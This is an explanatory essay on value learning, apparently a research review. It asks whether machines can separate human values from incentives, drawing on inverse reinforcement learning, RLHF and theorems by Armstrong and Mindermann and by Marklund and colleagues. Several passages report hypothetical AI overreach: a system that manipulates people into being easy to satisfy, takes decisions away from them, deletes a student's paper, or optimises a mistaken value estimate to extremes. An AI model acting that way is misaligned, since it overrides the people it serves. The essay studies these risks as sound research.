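# Separating human values from the incentives that distort them in value learning

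## Values, incentives and machines that learn from people

Value learning is any method by which a machine estimates what people value from evidence about them. That evidence comes from people who work for wages, compete for status, scroll through feeds that companies designed to hold their attention, and want to be liked. What they do and say reflects these pressures as well as what they care about. Researchers in artificial intelligence have not settled whether a machine can tell the two apart, or what it would have to assume to do so. The question is much older in economics and philosophy, and remains open there too.

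Researchers took up value learning because writing values into a program by hand looks hopeless. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's proposal to train a system to recognise happiness in faces and voices and then have it bring about as much happiness as possible. Such a system would score best by manufacturing huge numbers of animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. If the programmers forbade animatronics, it would use the next-best strategy they had not forbidden. Soares's alternative is to have the system learn values from labelled examples. Programs can already learn to spot cats in videos this way, though nobody can write down a rule for it, and perhaps they could learn to recognise good outcomes too.

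Examples can mislead a program that learns from them. Soares retells a parable about a program that learned to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them, then failed on new pictures. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Incentives can mislead a program that learns values from people in the same way. If people are always paid for doing what they believe is right, the program may learn to track the pay instead of the belief.

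### What the words mean

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and treats as a reason for choosing, though accounts differ on what makes a value genuine. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another, whatever produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". An incentive is a reward or penalty that other people, a market, an institution or a system's design attaches to an action. A distortion is a difference, caused by an incentive or a bias, between what a person values and what their behaviour, ratings or statements suggest.

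Computer scientists often use these words in other ways. Stuart Russell, quoted at length in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, uses "value" to mean roughly what economists mean by utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". He prefers to talk about preferences, so that nobody imagines he wants to install a moral code. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, a value is a numerical estimate of future reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, complains that researchers mix this sense with the moral one in their papers without always saying which they mean.

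Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a substitute for them. A system that learns from preferences in this way records that someone ranked X above Y but has no way to record why. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of a person who puts career before relationships. The choice looks the same whether the person is motivated by ambition or social pressure.

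A revealed preference is one an observer infers from what a person does, and a stated preference is one the person reports. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, with no reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they had, it would make little sense to ask whether a choice misrepresents a preference. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) allow for such a mismatch in *How are preferences revealed?* by distinguishing the tastes that would make a person's actions rational from the person's actual interests. They list five factors that make the two more likely to differ, including marketing by third parties.

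Beshears and colleagues count reported preferences as one of six useful kinds of evidence about people's actual interests. But when asked what they want, people distort their answers to look good, to please the questioner or to keep a job.

### Behaviour, comparisons and text

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and finds the behaviour that collects the most reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty they call degeneracy. A function that gives everything the same number fits any behaviour, since it makes no act worse than another. As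 a rule of thumb, they chose a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by as much as possible. They also assumed the behaviour was optimal, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) still describes the method as assuming that people act effectively to get what they want.

Plenty of things are hard to demonstrate and easy to recognise. A person cannot show a many-jointed simulated robot how to do a backflip but can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made use of this. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one. A program fitted a reward function to the answers while an agent trained to maximise that function, and about an hour of human time was enough for the backflip. The fitting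 step assumes that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards the function assigns to the two clips. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues also allowed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. That takes care of slips. It does nothing about a rater who leans steadily one way because of pay or flattery, and the fitted function will absorb a steady lean as if it were a preference.

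This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues brought it to general-purpose language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), with people ranking several answers to the same request. Their raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Lambert explains that RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. It is still used because most tasks have no such check. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe language generation as a decision problem without a reward function, so developers have to supply one from human data. The reward they supply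 is a score, and according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards learned from feedback generally have no explicit link to any particular human value.

Text is the remaining source. Language models first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of writing, and they pick up dispositions in the process. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that differed only in what it contained about AI systems. Models trained on more favourable accounts of AI behaved better on the paper's alignment tests. Training text seems to have more effect when it comes early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), adding reflections based on a written set of values from the start of training changed a model's priorities, but adding them only at the end did not.

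How often an opinion appears in the training data also matters. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned three models on survey answers that mixed the majority opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the more common group more heavily than the training data did. This excess largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though they still leaned towards the better-represented group. If the same holds for writing in general, a model could amplify the effect of an incentive that makes one kind of sentence more common.

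### A journalist whose pay follows traffic

Suppose a reporter on a local news site earns a bonus that rises with the number of people who open her stories. She has tested forty household taps for lead, and three exceeded the legal limit. She could call the story "Three of 40 taps fail lead test", but she calls it "Is your water poisoning your children?" and gets five times the readers. An IRL system would learn from her choice and a hundred like it. An RLHF system would learn from which headline readers or hired raters picked. A language model would train on the headline along with other text from the web.

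The bonus can enter this evidence at four places.

A bonus may change what a headline writer does while her values stay the same. She cares about informing people and dislikes alarming headlines, but she writes them because she needs the money for rent. If the bonus ended, she would return to plain headlines within a week. A value-learning system given the pay formula could account for the bonus, but if it had only the headlines, it would wrongly infer that she prefers alarming ones.

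A traffic bonus can also make a journalist's means look like an end. She checks the traffic figures every hour, plans her week around them and, when a friend asks what she wants from the job, says "more readers". She wants readers because the bonus from a good quarter lets her spend a month on a proper investigation. Traffic is an instrumental goal, something she wants only as a means, but to an observer it looks like a terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake. Asking her doesn't help, because she names the means. She would lose interest in traffic if the bonus ended, but while it lasts, nothing in her conduct shows this.

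Over enough years, the bonus may change what she values. She may come to believe that a story few people opened was a poor story, and keep believing it even on a fixed salary. Ending the bonus would then reveal no different value underneath. Examining more headlines will not settle whether the newer value is really hers. Philosophers ask a similar question about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited or unjust options.

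Finally, the bonus may change what readers reward. People who see alarming headlines every morning learn to skip plain ones, rival sites start writing alarming headlines too, and soon even a colleague with no bonus finds that only alarming stories get read. Clicks, ratings and the archive then all favor alarm, so a machine can learn that bias without ever observing the reporter. Edelman and colleagues describe a similar drift between institutions, in which a person's wish for connection becomes "daily active users" to a platform, "ad impressions" to advertisers and "quarterly revenue" to the market. Some writers extend the worry to society as a whole, which they consider a bad teacher because it rewards behavior it condemns.

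All four can be true of the same headline, and a correction that suits one case can do harm in another. Subtracting the effect of the bonus is right if the reporter writes against her convictions, but if her convictions have changed, it will make the machine act on a preference for plain headlines that she gave up years ago.

### Tests of a clean line

A clean line between values and incentives would require no contested value judgement to draw. Competent judges would draw it in the same place, and any remaining errors would do little harm when a machine optimised the result.

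Contested judgements are hard to avoid. Some economists set aside choices made under conditions such as addiction, and some philosophers correct preferences by asking what a person would want with full information. Edelman and colleagues object that every such correction relies on an outside judgement, because somebody has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and how much information counts as full. Their own proposal, to represent values in a richer form than rankings, also relies on a judgement, though a widely shared one, because it starts from "things most people would recognize as legitimate values". Suppose the reporter also hopes for a press prize, and the hope makes her check her facts twice. The prize is an incentive just as the bonus is, so anyone who strips out the bonus and leaves the prize has already decided which conduct is better.

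A value judgement might still be workable if competent people all made it the same way. The best evidence at hand on whether they do is indirect. When Smart and colleagues sorted their 94 papers with a questionnaire they had written themselves, pairs of them agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, and 53% on whether its account of values is "thin" (merely calculating) or "thick" (set in a social context). These were colleagues reading published texts that they could reread, which someone judging a stranger's motives can't do.

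An error in a machine's estimate of human values does more harm the harder the machine optimizes for that estimate. Soares quotes Russell's warning that a system whose objective omits some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Imitation is fairly safe, because a program that copies the reporter writes headlines about as alarming as hers. What some researchers call ambitious value learning aims higher. *What is ambitious value learning?* explains that imitation can at best match human performance, while a machine that knew what people care about could surpass it. That added power would also magnify any mistake. The machine's estimate might be nearly perfect, with accuracy and public service included, but still wrongly contain traffic as a minor goal. That goal leads a human reporter to write an occasional lurid headline, but it may decide most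 of what readers see if a system can test a million wordings on a million of them.

### Whether there is anything to separate

Some researchers think people have values separate from their incentives, and that a good enough method could find them. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a study of how people weigh one another's interests in economic games, concludes that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself. Edelman and colleagues trust choices less, but they also want to distinguish enduring values from fads, addictions and outside pressure, and they look to what a person would endorse on reflection. On this view, the reporter cared about her readers before the bonus and may still care about them.

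Smart and colleagues draw on anthropology to describe values as things people construct in particular social and cultural settings. They argue that even the self-interested chooser of economic theory reflects life in market societies, which did not exist for most of human history. Taking away the reporter's bonus would not uncover values free of any social setting, because she would still have an editor, a professional code and a journalism school that taught her to prize accuracy.

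As history, this is hard to dispute, since everyone's values come from somewhere, but it does not make all origins equal. The reporter might look back on her training with gratitude and on the bonus with resentment, and that difference would be real even though both shaped her. But a machine that used this difference to sort her values would have to treat her considered approval as the standard, and the bonus has had years to influence that approval too.

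## Inferring the goals of a person whose rationality is unknown

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how well she goes about getting it, and an observer sees neither directly. When the reporter writes an alarming headline for the bonus, she may be getting what she wants or giving in to a temptation. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer cannot tell which, however much behaviour they see, unless they assume something about how rational she is. It also argues that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, does not remove the need for such an assumption.

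### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with outputs from −1 to 1. The planner p is the process, biases included, that turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in each situation. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's actual policy.

A planner has to produce an output for every possible reward function, including those the person does not have. A fully rational planner produces plain headlines from a preference for plain ones and alarming headlines from a preference for alarming ones. A planner that includes a weakness for money might produce alarming headlines from either preference whenever there is a bonus.

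The machine in the paper is given the reporter's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have never come up, and an accurate model of how the world responds to her. It can already predict her behavior perfectly, so observing her for another ten years would give it no new information.

Even so, Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Since R can be anything, the reporter's behaviour does not rule out any reward function. What she wants is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of this kind of data can determine it uniquely.

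It sounds like a trick, because nobody believes in a reporter who would write the same headlines whatever she wanted. But nothing the machine has seen counts against her. People dismiss the idea because they already have a view of how wanting leads to doing, and the machine has no such view until somebody supplies one. Armstrong and Mindermann put this in terms of probability. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, an observer has to add up over all the planners:

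P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) · P(p).

The observer has to supply the last factor, the probability of each planner before any evidence. This has been seen as a case of David Hume's point that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be.

Ng and Russell found that many reward functions can explain the same behavior. This ambiguity is harder to resolve when a person's rationality is unknown. If a machine can assume that she acts optimally, it can clear up much of the ambiguity by watching her in enough different environments. Without that assumption, new environments don't help, because a wrong reward function can still fit her behavior in all of them if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning a model of how she turns goals into actions.

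### Three explanations that fit perfectly

Anyone who has the policy can easily build three pairs that fit it. In the lead story, for example, the reporter chose the alarming headline over the plain one.

| Planner | Reward for the alarming headline | Reward for the plain headline | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: ignores the reward and writes what she in fact writes | 0 | 0 | Anything, since every outcome scores the same |
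| Greedy: picks whatever scores highest right now | 1 | 0 | Keep the alarming headlines coming |
| Anti-greedy: picks whatever scores lowest right now | −1 | 0 | Replace her headline with a different one |

Under the indifferent planner, the reporter wants nothing and acts purely out of habit. Under the greedy planner, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, even when she misspells the mayor's name. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, so she always does what she least wants. All three pairs predict every headline she will write, and so does the account most of her friends would give, that she wants to inform people but the bonus sways her.

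If the machine only had to predict her, it could use any of these. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, illustrates this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment can distinguish this theory from general relativity, and an engineer could calculate with either. Similarly, two accounts of a person's preferences that predict the same behaviour always keep the same relative probability. But a machine might act on these accounts, and satisfying the preferences in one could be disastrous according to the other.

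A commenter under the post suggests that a machine could decide that a man drinks coffee by mistake and would really prefer to do without it. By similar reasoning, it could decide that he is making a mistake in not taking heroin, since he would behave as if he wanted it once he tried it. Most people accept the first inference and reject the second, though nothing in the man's behaviour justifies the distinction.

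### How much harm a wrong guess can do

A cautious machine might look for a course of action that is tolerable whatever the reporter wants. The usual measure of failure here is regret, the gap between the best total a machine could have earned under a reward function and the total it did earn. Writing m for the machine's policy,

Reg(m, R) = (best possible total under R) − (total that m earns under R).

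For any policy m, there is a reward function under which m's regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

A reward function R and its opposite, −R, show why. Every point m earns under R is a point it loses under −R, so its two regrets add up to the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals under R. At least one regret must therefore be half that difference or more. Suppose the machine writes 100 headlines, and R gives 1 to a plain headline and −1 to an alarming one. If it writes only plain headlines, its regret is 0 under R and 200 under −R. If it writes fifty of each, its regret is 100 under both, and no mixture brings the larger regret below 100.

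This bound is a worst case. It does not make −R likely, and it would not apply to an observer with good grounds for excluding −R. Armstrong and Mindermann credit the bound to Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for a machine that receives a corrupted version of its reward. One reviewer for NIPS 2018, where Armstrong and Mindermann's paper appeared, thought they should say less about this result and more about simplicity, which was their main new contribution.

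### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists face a similar problem all the time, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann gave the machine the most general preference for simplicity they knew, in which a thing's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

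You can recover the policy from any fitting pair by running the planner on the reward function, which takes one short extra instruction. The policy is therefore never much longer to describe than the shortest fitting pair. Each of the three pairs in the table can be described with the policy and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else". So all three are within a few lines of the shortest fitting pair. If the shortest pair takes a million bits to describe, these might take a million and a few hundred.

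Even a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a sign-flipped rival that fits equally well. Suppose the reporter's friends would explain her behaviour with the planner p and the reward function R. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what p would do. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel, and it is only slightly longer to write down. A common way to turn length into probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit. If the flip adds three bits, the flipped account is one-eighth as probable as the original. Between these two accounts, that leaves about a one in nine chance that she hates everything she seems to love, and no observation of her behaviour can reduce it.

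All of this depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. The lengths of descriptions in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair and every other pair takes a billion characters. Occam's razor would select the correct pair in that language, but the designer would need to know the pair already. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as negating a reward function have short programs, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

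Changing the measure of complexity does not help much either. The difficulty remains even if the measure also counts running time. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, which is the less secure half of the argument. Their evidence is how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that described a person properly would have to include the strength of every such effect, which the pairs in the table don't. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked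 for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

They call this a conjecture, and it has a gap. The sensible pair may be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated. If upbringing and evolution gave the reporter some goals and a faulty way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her headlines might have to include both. A NIPS reviewer objected that the submitted version made a strong assumption here without justifying it, although the authors' reply satisfied that reviewer. The sign flip doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the friendly account were the shortest, its opposite would be only a few bits longer.

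### Assuming that people are nearly rational

The obvious approach is to make a few assumptions about the person's rationality and learn the rest. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people. They begin with the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks and starts a month early, but still misses the deadline. A person would say the student misjudged the time. A machine that attributed the behaviour to a weakness for immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

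They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the machine was given the person's goals on some tasks, so it could learn her mistakes there and correct for them elsewhere. In the other, it was given none of her goals, but they assumed she was close to rational. The machine started with a planner that imitated a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and its estimates of her goals together until they fitted her behaviour.

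The simulated people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were twelve kinds of people: shortsighted ones, ones who gave in to nearby temptations, ones who were too confident or not confident enough, a perfectly rational one, and a noisier version of each. Shah and colleagues scored each method by the share of the maximum reward a machine would collect by pursuing the goals it had inferred. The average score was 89.5% when the goals on some tasks were known and 86.4% with the near-rational start. Without the near-rational start, it fell to 2.6%.

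That last version predicted people's moves better. For the perfectly rational demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves on new grids, against 63.6% for the version with the near-rational start. It also scored exactly 2.6% for all twelve kinds of person, which suggests that its planner had learned to produce the moves while hardly using the reward, much like the indifferent planner in the table. The theorem implies that this can happen, and here it happened in an ordinary neural network that was not designed to behave this way.

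The value of the assumption depends on how well it fits the demonstrator. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner that assumes near-perfect rationality, it reached 98.1% on the rational demonstrator but 8.7% on a noisy version of that demonstrator. Their conclusion was mixed because the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network to imitate planning. They worked only with simulations, where they could check the inferred goals against the true ones, which nobody can do for the reporter.

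Outside games, people's goals are also rarely known. Economists have long estimated preferences from sequences of choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares their methods with those of computer scientists. An observer cannot infer a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once from behaviour alone, but can infer the beliefs if the reward is known, as when someone is trying to win a game. A machine could watch the reporter play chess and learn what kinds of mistakes she makes. It would then have to assume she makes the same kinds of mistakes with headlines, but Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases for different tasks.

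Assuming that people are nearly rational can work well when nobody seriously disputes their goals. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It weighs traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Some newer methods assume a more realistic planner. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) assumed that a simulated person forgets in a particular way and otherwise acts as well as her beliefs allow, and they recovered her memory limit from fewer than 100 observed steps. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets people look different distances ahead but assumes that they pursue the same reward at every distance. A reporter who thinks about the bonus when she looks a day ahead and about her readers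 when she looks a year ahead would violate that assumption.

### A biased person in one world and an unbiased person in another

All these methods assume the machine knows the world the person is acting in. If it doesn't, a person who misreads her experience can look exactly like someone who reads hers correctly but is acting in a different world. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this in *From Observation to Intervention* for a person who chooses repeatedly between options and learns from the results.

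Suppose the reporter wants to write stories that help her readers, and chooses each week between a council story and a water story. She keeps a range of beliefs about how often each kind helps them. Each week she draws one guess from each range, writes the kind with the higher guess, then updates her beliefs based on the result. This method is called Thompson sampling. The machine observes which stories she writes but not their results.

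She also has a fixed bias, which two numbers describe. One is u, the chance that she sees a real success as a success, and the other is v, the chance that she sees a real failure as a success. A kind of story with a true success rate of μ then looks to her as if it had a rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose the true success rate is 0.5 for council stories and 0.8 for water stories. She notices every success, so u = 1, but polite letters from readers make her count a fifth of her failures as successes, so v = 0.2. She therefore sees a success rate of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 for council stories and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 for water stories.

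Now suppose an unbiased reporter works in a town where the true rates are 0.6 and 0.84. If both reporters start with the same beliefs, their chances of choosing each story match in the first week. Whichever story they choose, their chances of recording a success also match, and they update in the same way, so their chances of choosing each story match in every later week. No test that uses only their choices can tell the reporters apart better than chance. When Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on thousands of simulated histories, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

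In this example the bias does little damage, because water stories still rank higher. A different bias can reverse the order. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, values from one of the paper's simulations, the council stories would look like 0.55 and the water stories like 0.40. The reporter would drift towards the worse option, and a machine that saw only her choices could not distinguish a reporter who was misreading her readers from one whose council stories really did help more. An observer who sees the true results can distinguish the two, as the simulations confirmed, so it would be useful for the machine to find out how the stories turned out.

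Biechy and colleagues also showed that a machine can sometimes find a bias by interfering. They modelled confirmation bias in a reporter: the more confident she is in a kind of story, the more likely she is to see its failures as successes. The machine makes that kind of story fail repeatedly. An unbiased reporter soon gives it up, while a biased one who is confident enough keeps seeing successes and carries on. With a long enough run of failures, the machine can tell the two apart with an arbitrarily small chance of error. In the simulations, telling them apart well took 16 rounds when the machine also dictated the reporter's choices and 27 when she chose freely. The guaranteed upper limit was 260 rounds.

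Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would drive most people away, and they say fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. The method can also fail outright when the bias is fixed. If v = 0, a forced failure looks like a failure to both the biased reporter and her unbiased double, so their choices stay indistinguishable however many failures the machine arranges. If v = 0.2, the biased reporter sees about one forced failure in five as a success, while her double sees none that way, so their choices no longer match. Biechy and colleagues do not establish how well a machine could exploit that difference, or whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

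All this assumes that both reporters want successes. A reporter who keeps writing about water after sixteen failures may not see them, or she may see them and care more about water than about helping the readers she has. The experiment excludes the second possibility because the researchers fixed everyone's goals in advance.

### People who are still learning what they like

People may also act against their own preferences because they haven't yet learned what those preferences are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of films before finding that they like thrillers. The choices they make before then are a poor guide to their taste, and the machine has to allow for this without knowing what they will end up preferring.

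One way to model such a person is to assume she learns well enough that the average amount she loses by not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero in the long run. A machine can then find her favourite option by the crude rule of assuming she wants whatever she did last. In the simplest setting, the machine's total loss is at most one unit more than hers.

The machine can learn little else about her preferences. Suppose the reporter writes about water every day. She might value water stories at 1 and all others at 0, or she might value all stories equally and have picked water at random. Her behaviour is optimal in both cases, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that any method of estimating her full preferences will be badly wrong in at least one such case, however much of her behaviour it uses. If the site then stopped covering water, the machine could not tell whether she minded.

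With a stronger assumption, the machine can learn more from the same choices. Suppose she picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(βR), the rule behind the comparison formula of Christiano and colleagues, where β measures how consistently she picks what she values more. Then her less frequent choices are informative too. If she settles into writing 60% water stories, 30% council stories and 10% sport, and β is 1, water is worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more to her than council, and council is worth ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than sport. If β is 2, the same percentages give differences half as large. The machine can estimate these differences more accurately as data comes in, but only because it is given β and assumes she follows the rule.

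### What varying the bonus would show

An editor who wanted to know what the reporter really cares about would probably try changing her pay. Suppose the site pays the bonus only in randomly chosen weeks, and she writes alarming headlines 80% of the time with the bonus and 20% without it. That would be good evidence that the bonus affects what she writes.

Using the exponential rule with β = 1, a machine can infer that alarming headlines are worth ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39 to her relative to plain ones without the bonus, and +1.39 with it, so the bonus adds about 2.77. These figures don't necessarily separate her own taste (−1.39) from the distortion (2.77).

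That reading assumes that her behaviour in the weeks without a bonus reflects her values. But she may have always loved lurid headlines and hold back in those weeks for fear of what her old journalism teacher would think, while the bonus gives her an excuse. Or she may value both money and plain headlines, and make the trade she wants every week. All these accounts predict 80% and 20%. The experiment shows how her behaviour responds to pay, but not which behaviour expresses what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers this experiment, because the machine in the theorem is given what she would do at every level of pay.

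They work through a similar case in an appendix, where a machine can flip a switch that changes how a person behaves. The switch stands for manipulative adverts or, at the extreme, drugs and brain surgery. Before the switch is flipped, she acts in the best way to get one thing, and afterwards in the best way to get another. Her behaviour rules out that she has been fully rational and wanted the first thing all along. She may have been rational throughout while her wants changed, or she may still want the first thing but have been overridden by the switch. Hardly anyone would hesitate to say that brain surgery overrode her, but a bonus is much harder to classify.

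Letting the machine do the varying has its own risk. If it assigns even a small probability to a changed person truly wanting what she then pursues, it may score higher by its own measure if it changes her into someone easy to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that a machine that aims to satisfy an irrational person's preferences would do better by taking decisions away from her.

A machine could instead look at how the behaviour comes about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, and Bob is playing as if he had it. She stays in. If she wants his money, she has worked out the odds from the cards and expects to win. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win big, she has judged from his manner that he holds the winning pair. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, so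 a reward with its sign flipped is a plausible explanation of her play. Alice's reasoning would show which goal she has, provided the observer knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner. Labels might help with this in a computer program, but in a brain somebody would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents, which is itself an unsolved problem.

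### The assumptions people share

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premise a normative assumption. It defines what counts as a mistake or as a real value, and it can't be inferred from the data. Examples include "people are close to rational" and "nobody wants to misspell the mayor's name". The economists who decide which choices to set aside are also making normative assumptions.

People infer one another's goals without spelling out their assumptions. When a reporter misspells a name on a news site, everyone in the newsroom concludes that she slipped. But they have seen only what she did, and the theorem applies to them as much as to a machine, so the typo is just as compatible with her having wanted it. Each of them must therefore have relied on some further premise. Those premises must overlap, because otherwise their conclusions would vary across all the explanations that fit.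 Psychologists have proposed a similar account of how people understand one another. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes people as reasoning backwards from an action to a goal using a built-in model of rational action.

Her colleagues may have heard her groan when she saw the mistake. But a groan is also behaviour, and under the anti-greedy explanation she would groan at things that pleased her. To take the groan as a sign of regret, they have to assume that people's reactions mostly match what they want, and although that is an excellent assumption, they did not get it from watching her.

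Armstrong and Mindermann leave open where the shared premises come from, and cite evidence that people share them only to a limited extent. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a 1974 experiment about risky choices, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also change what people report about their own values. The newsroom that agrees about the typo may well split over the bonus, with half thinking the reporter has lost her way and half thinking she has finally admitted that she likes a big audience. A machine that learned its normative assumptions from the newsroom could rely on that agreement when judging the typo in the mayor's name, but would have to pick a side on the headlines.

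## Mistaking what people pursue as a means for what they want

Incentives work largely by making things useful. The bonus makes traffic useful to the reporter, just as exams make grades useful to students, and a machine that watches either of them may mistake an instrumental goal for a terminal one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that in one simple setting, even a slight mistake of this kind is enough to produce the worst possible result.

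They begin with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them only for her health. In the first case, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second, it should look for healthier ice cream. This problem is narrower than the one in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Alice acts sensibly in both cases. The assistant only has to work out how much of her choice comes from what she enjoys now and how much from what she expects later.

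### Immediate reward and long-run value

The reward r of a state, or situation, is how good it is in itself. Its long-run value V* also counts what is likely to follow. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate the difference with chess. A win has a reward of 1, a loss −1 and every other position 0. Keeping your queen safe therefore earns no reward, but it has a high long-run value because it helps you win.

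To define V*, let r* be the highest average reward per step that anyone could earn. Then

V*(s) = expected total of (reward at each step − r*), starting in s and acting as well as possible.

If V* is 5 points higher in one state than in another, starting there is worth 5 more points in total.

A machine has only an estimate of the person's reward function, r̂. Marklund and colleagues say that r̂ conflates reward and long-run value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

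c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*.

The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. When β is 10%, the estimate is 90% reward and 10% long-run value. The formula includes c and k because rescaling a reward function, or adding the same amount everywhere, does not change which policy is optimal.

### An example with three states

The proof uses three states, which could describe the reporter's working weeks. A routine week covering council meetings and sport is worth 0 to her. Occasionally a big story breaks, and she can spend a week writing alarming headlines about it. That week is worth −1 because she dislikes the work, but the bonus pays for a week of proper investigation, worth M. Then she goes back to routine work.

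Suppose a machine now plans her weeks and chooses each week whether to move or stay. Moving takes her from routine work to headlines with probability ε, and from headlines to an investigation with certainty. Staying keeps her where she is, except that an investigation always leads back to routine work.

Let M be 20 and ε be 1 in 100. If the machine always moves, she will spend, on average, one week on headlines and one on an investigation for every 100 weeks of routine work. Her average reward is (0 − 1 + 20)/102 ≈ 0.19 a week, which is the highest possible. If the machine moves her to headlines and keeps her there, her average reward is −1 a week, which is the lowest possible.

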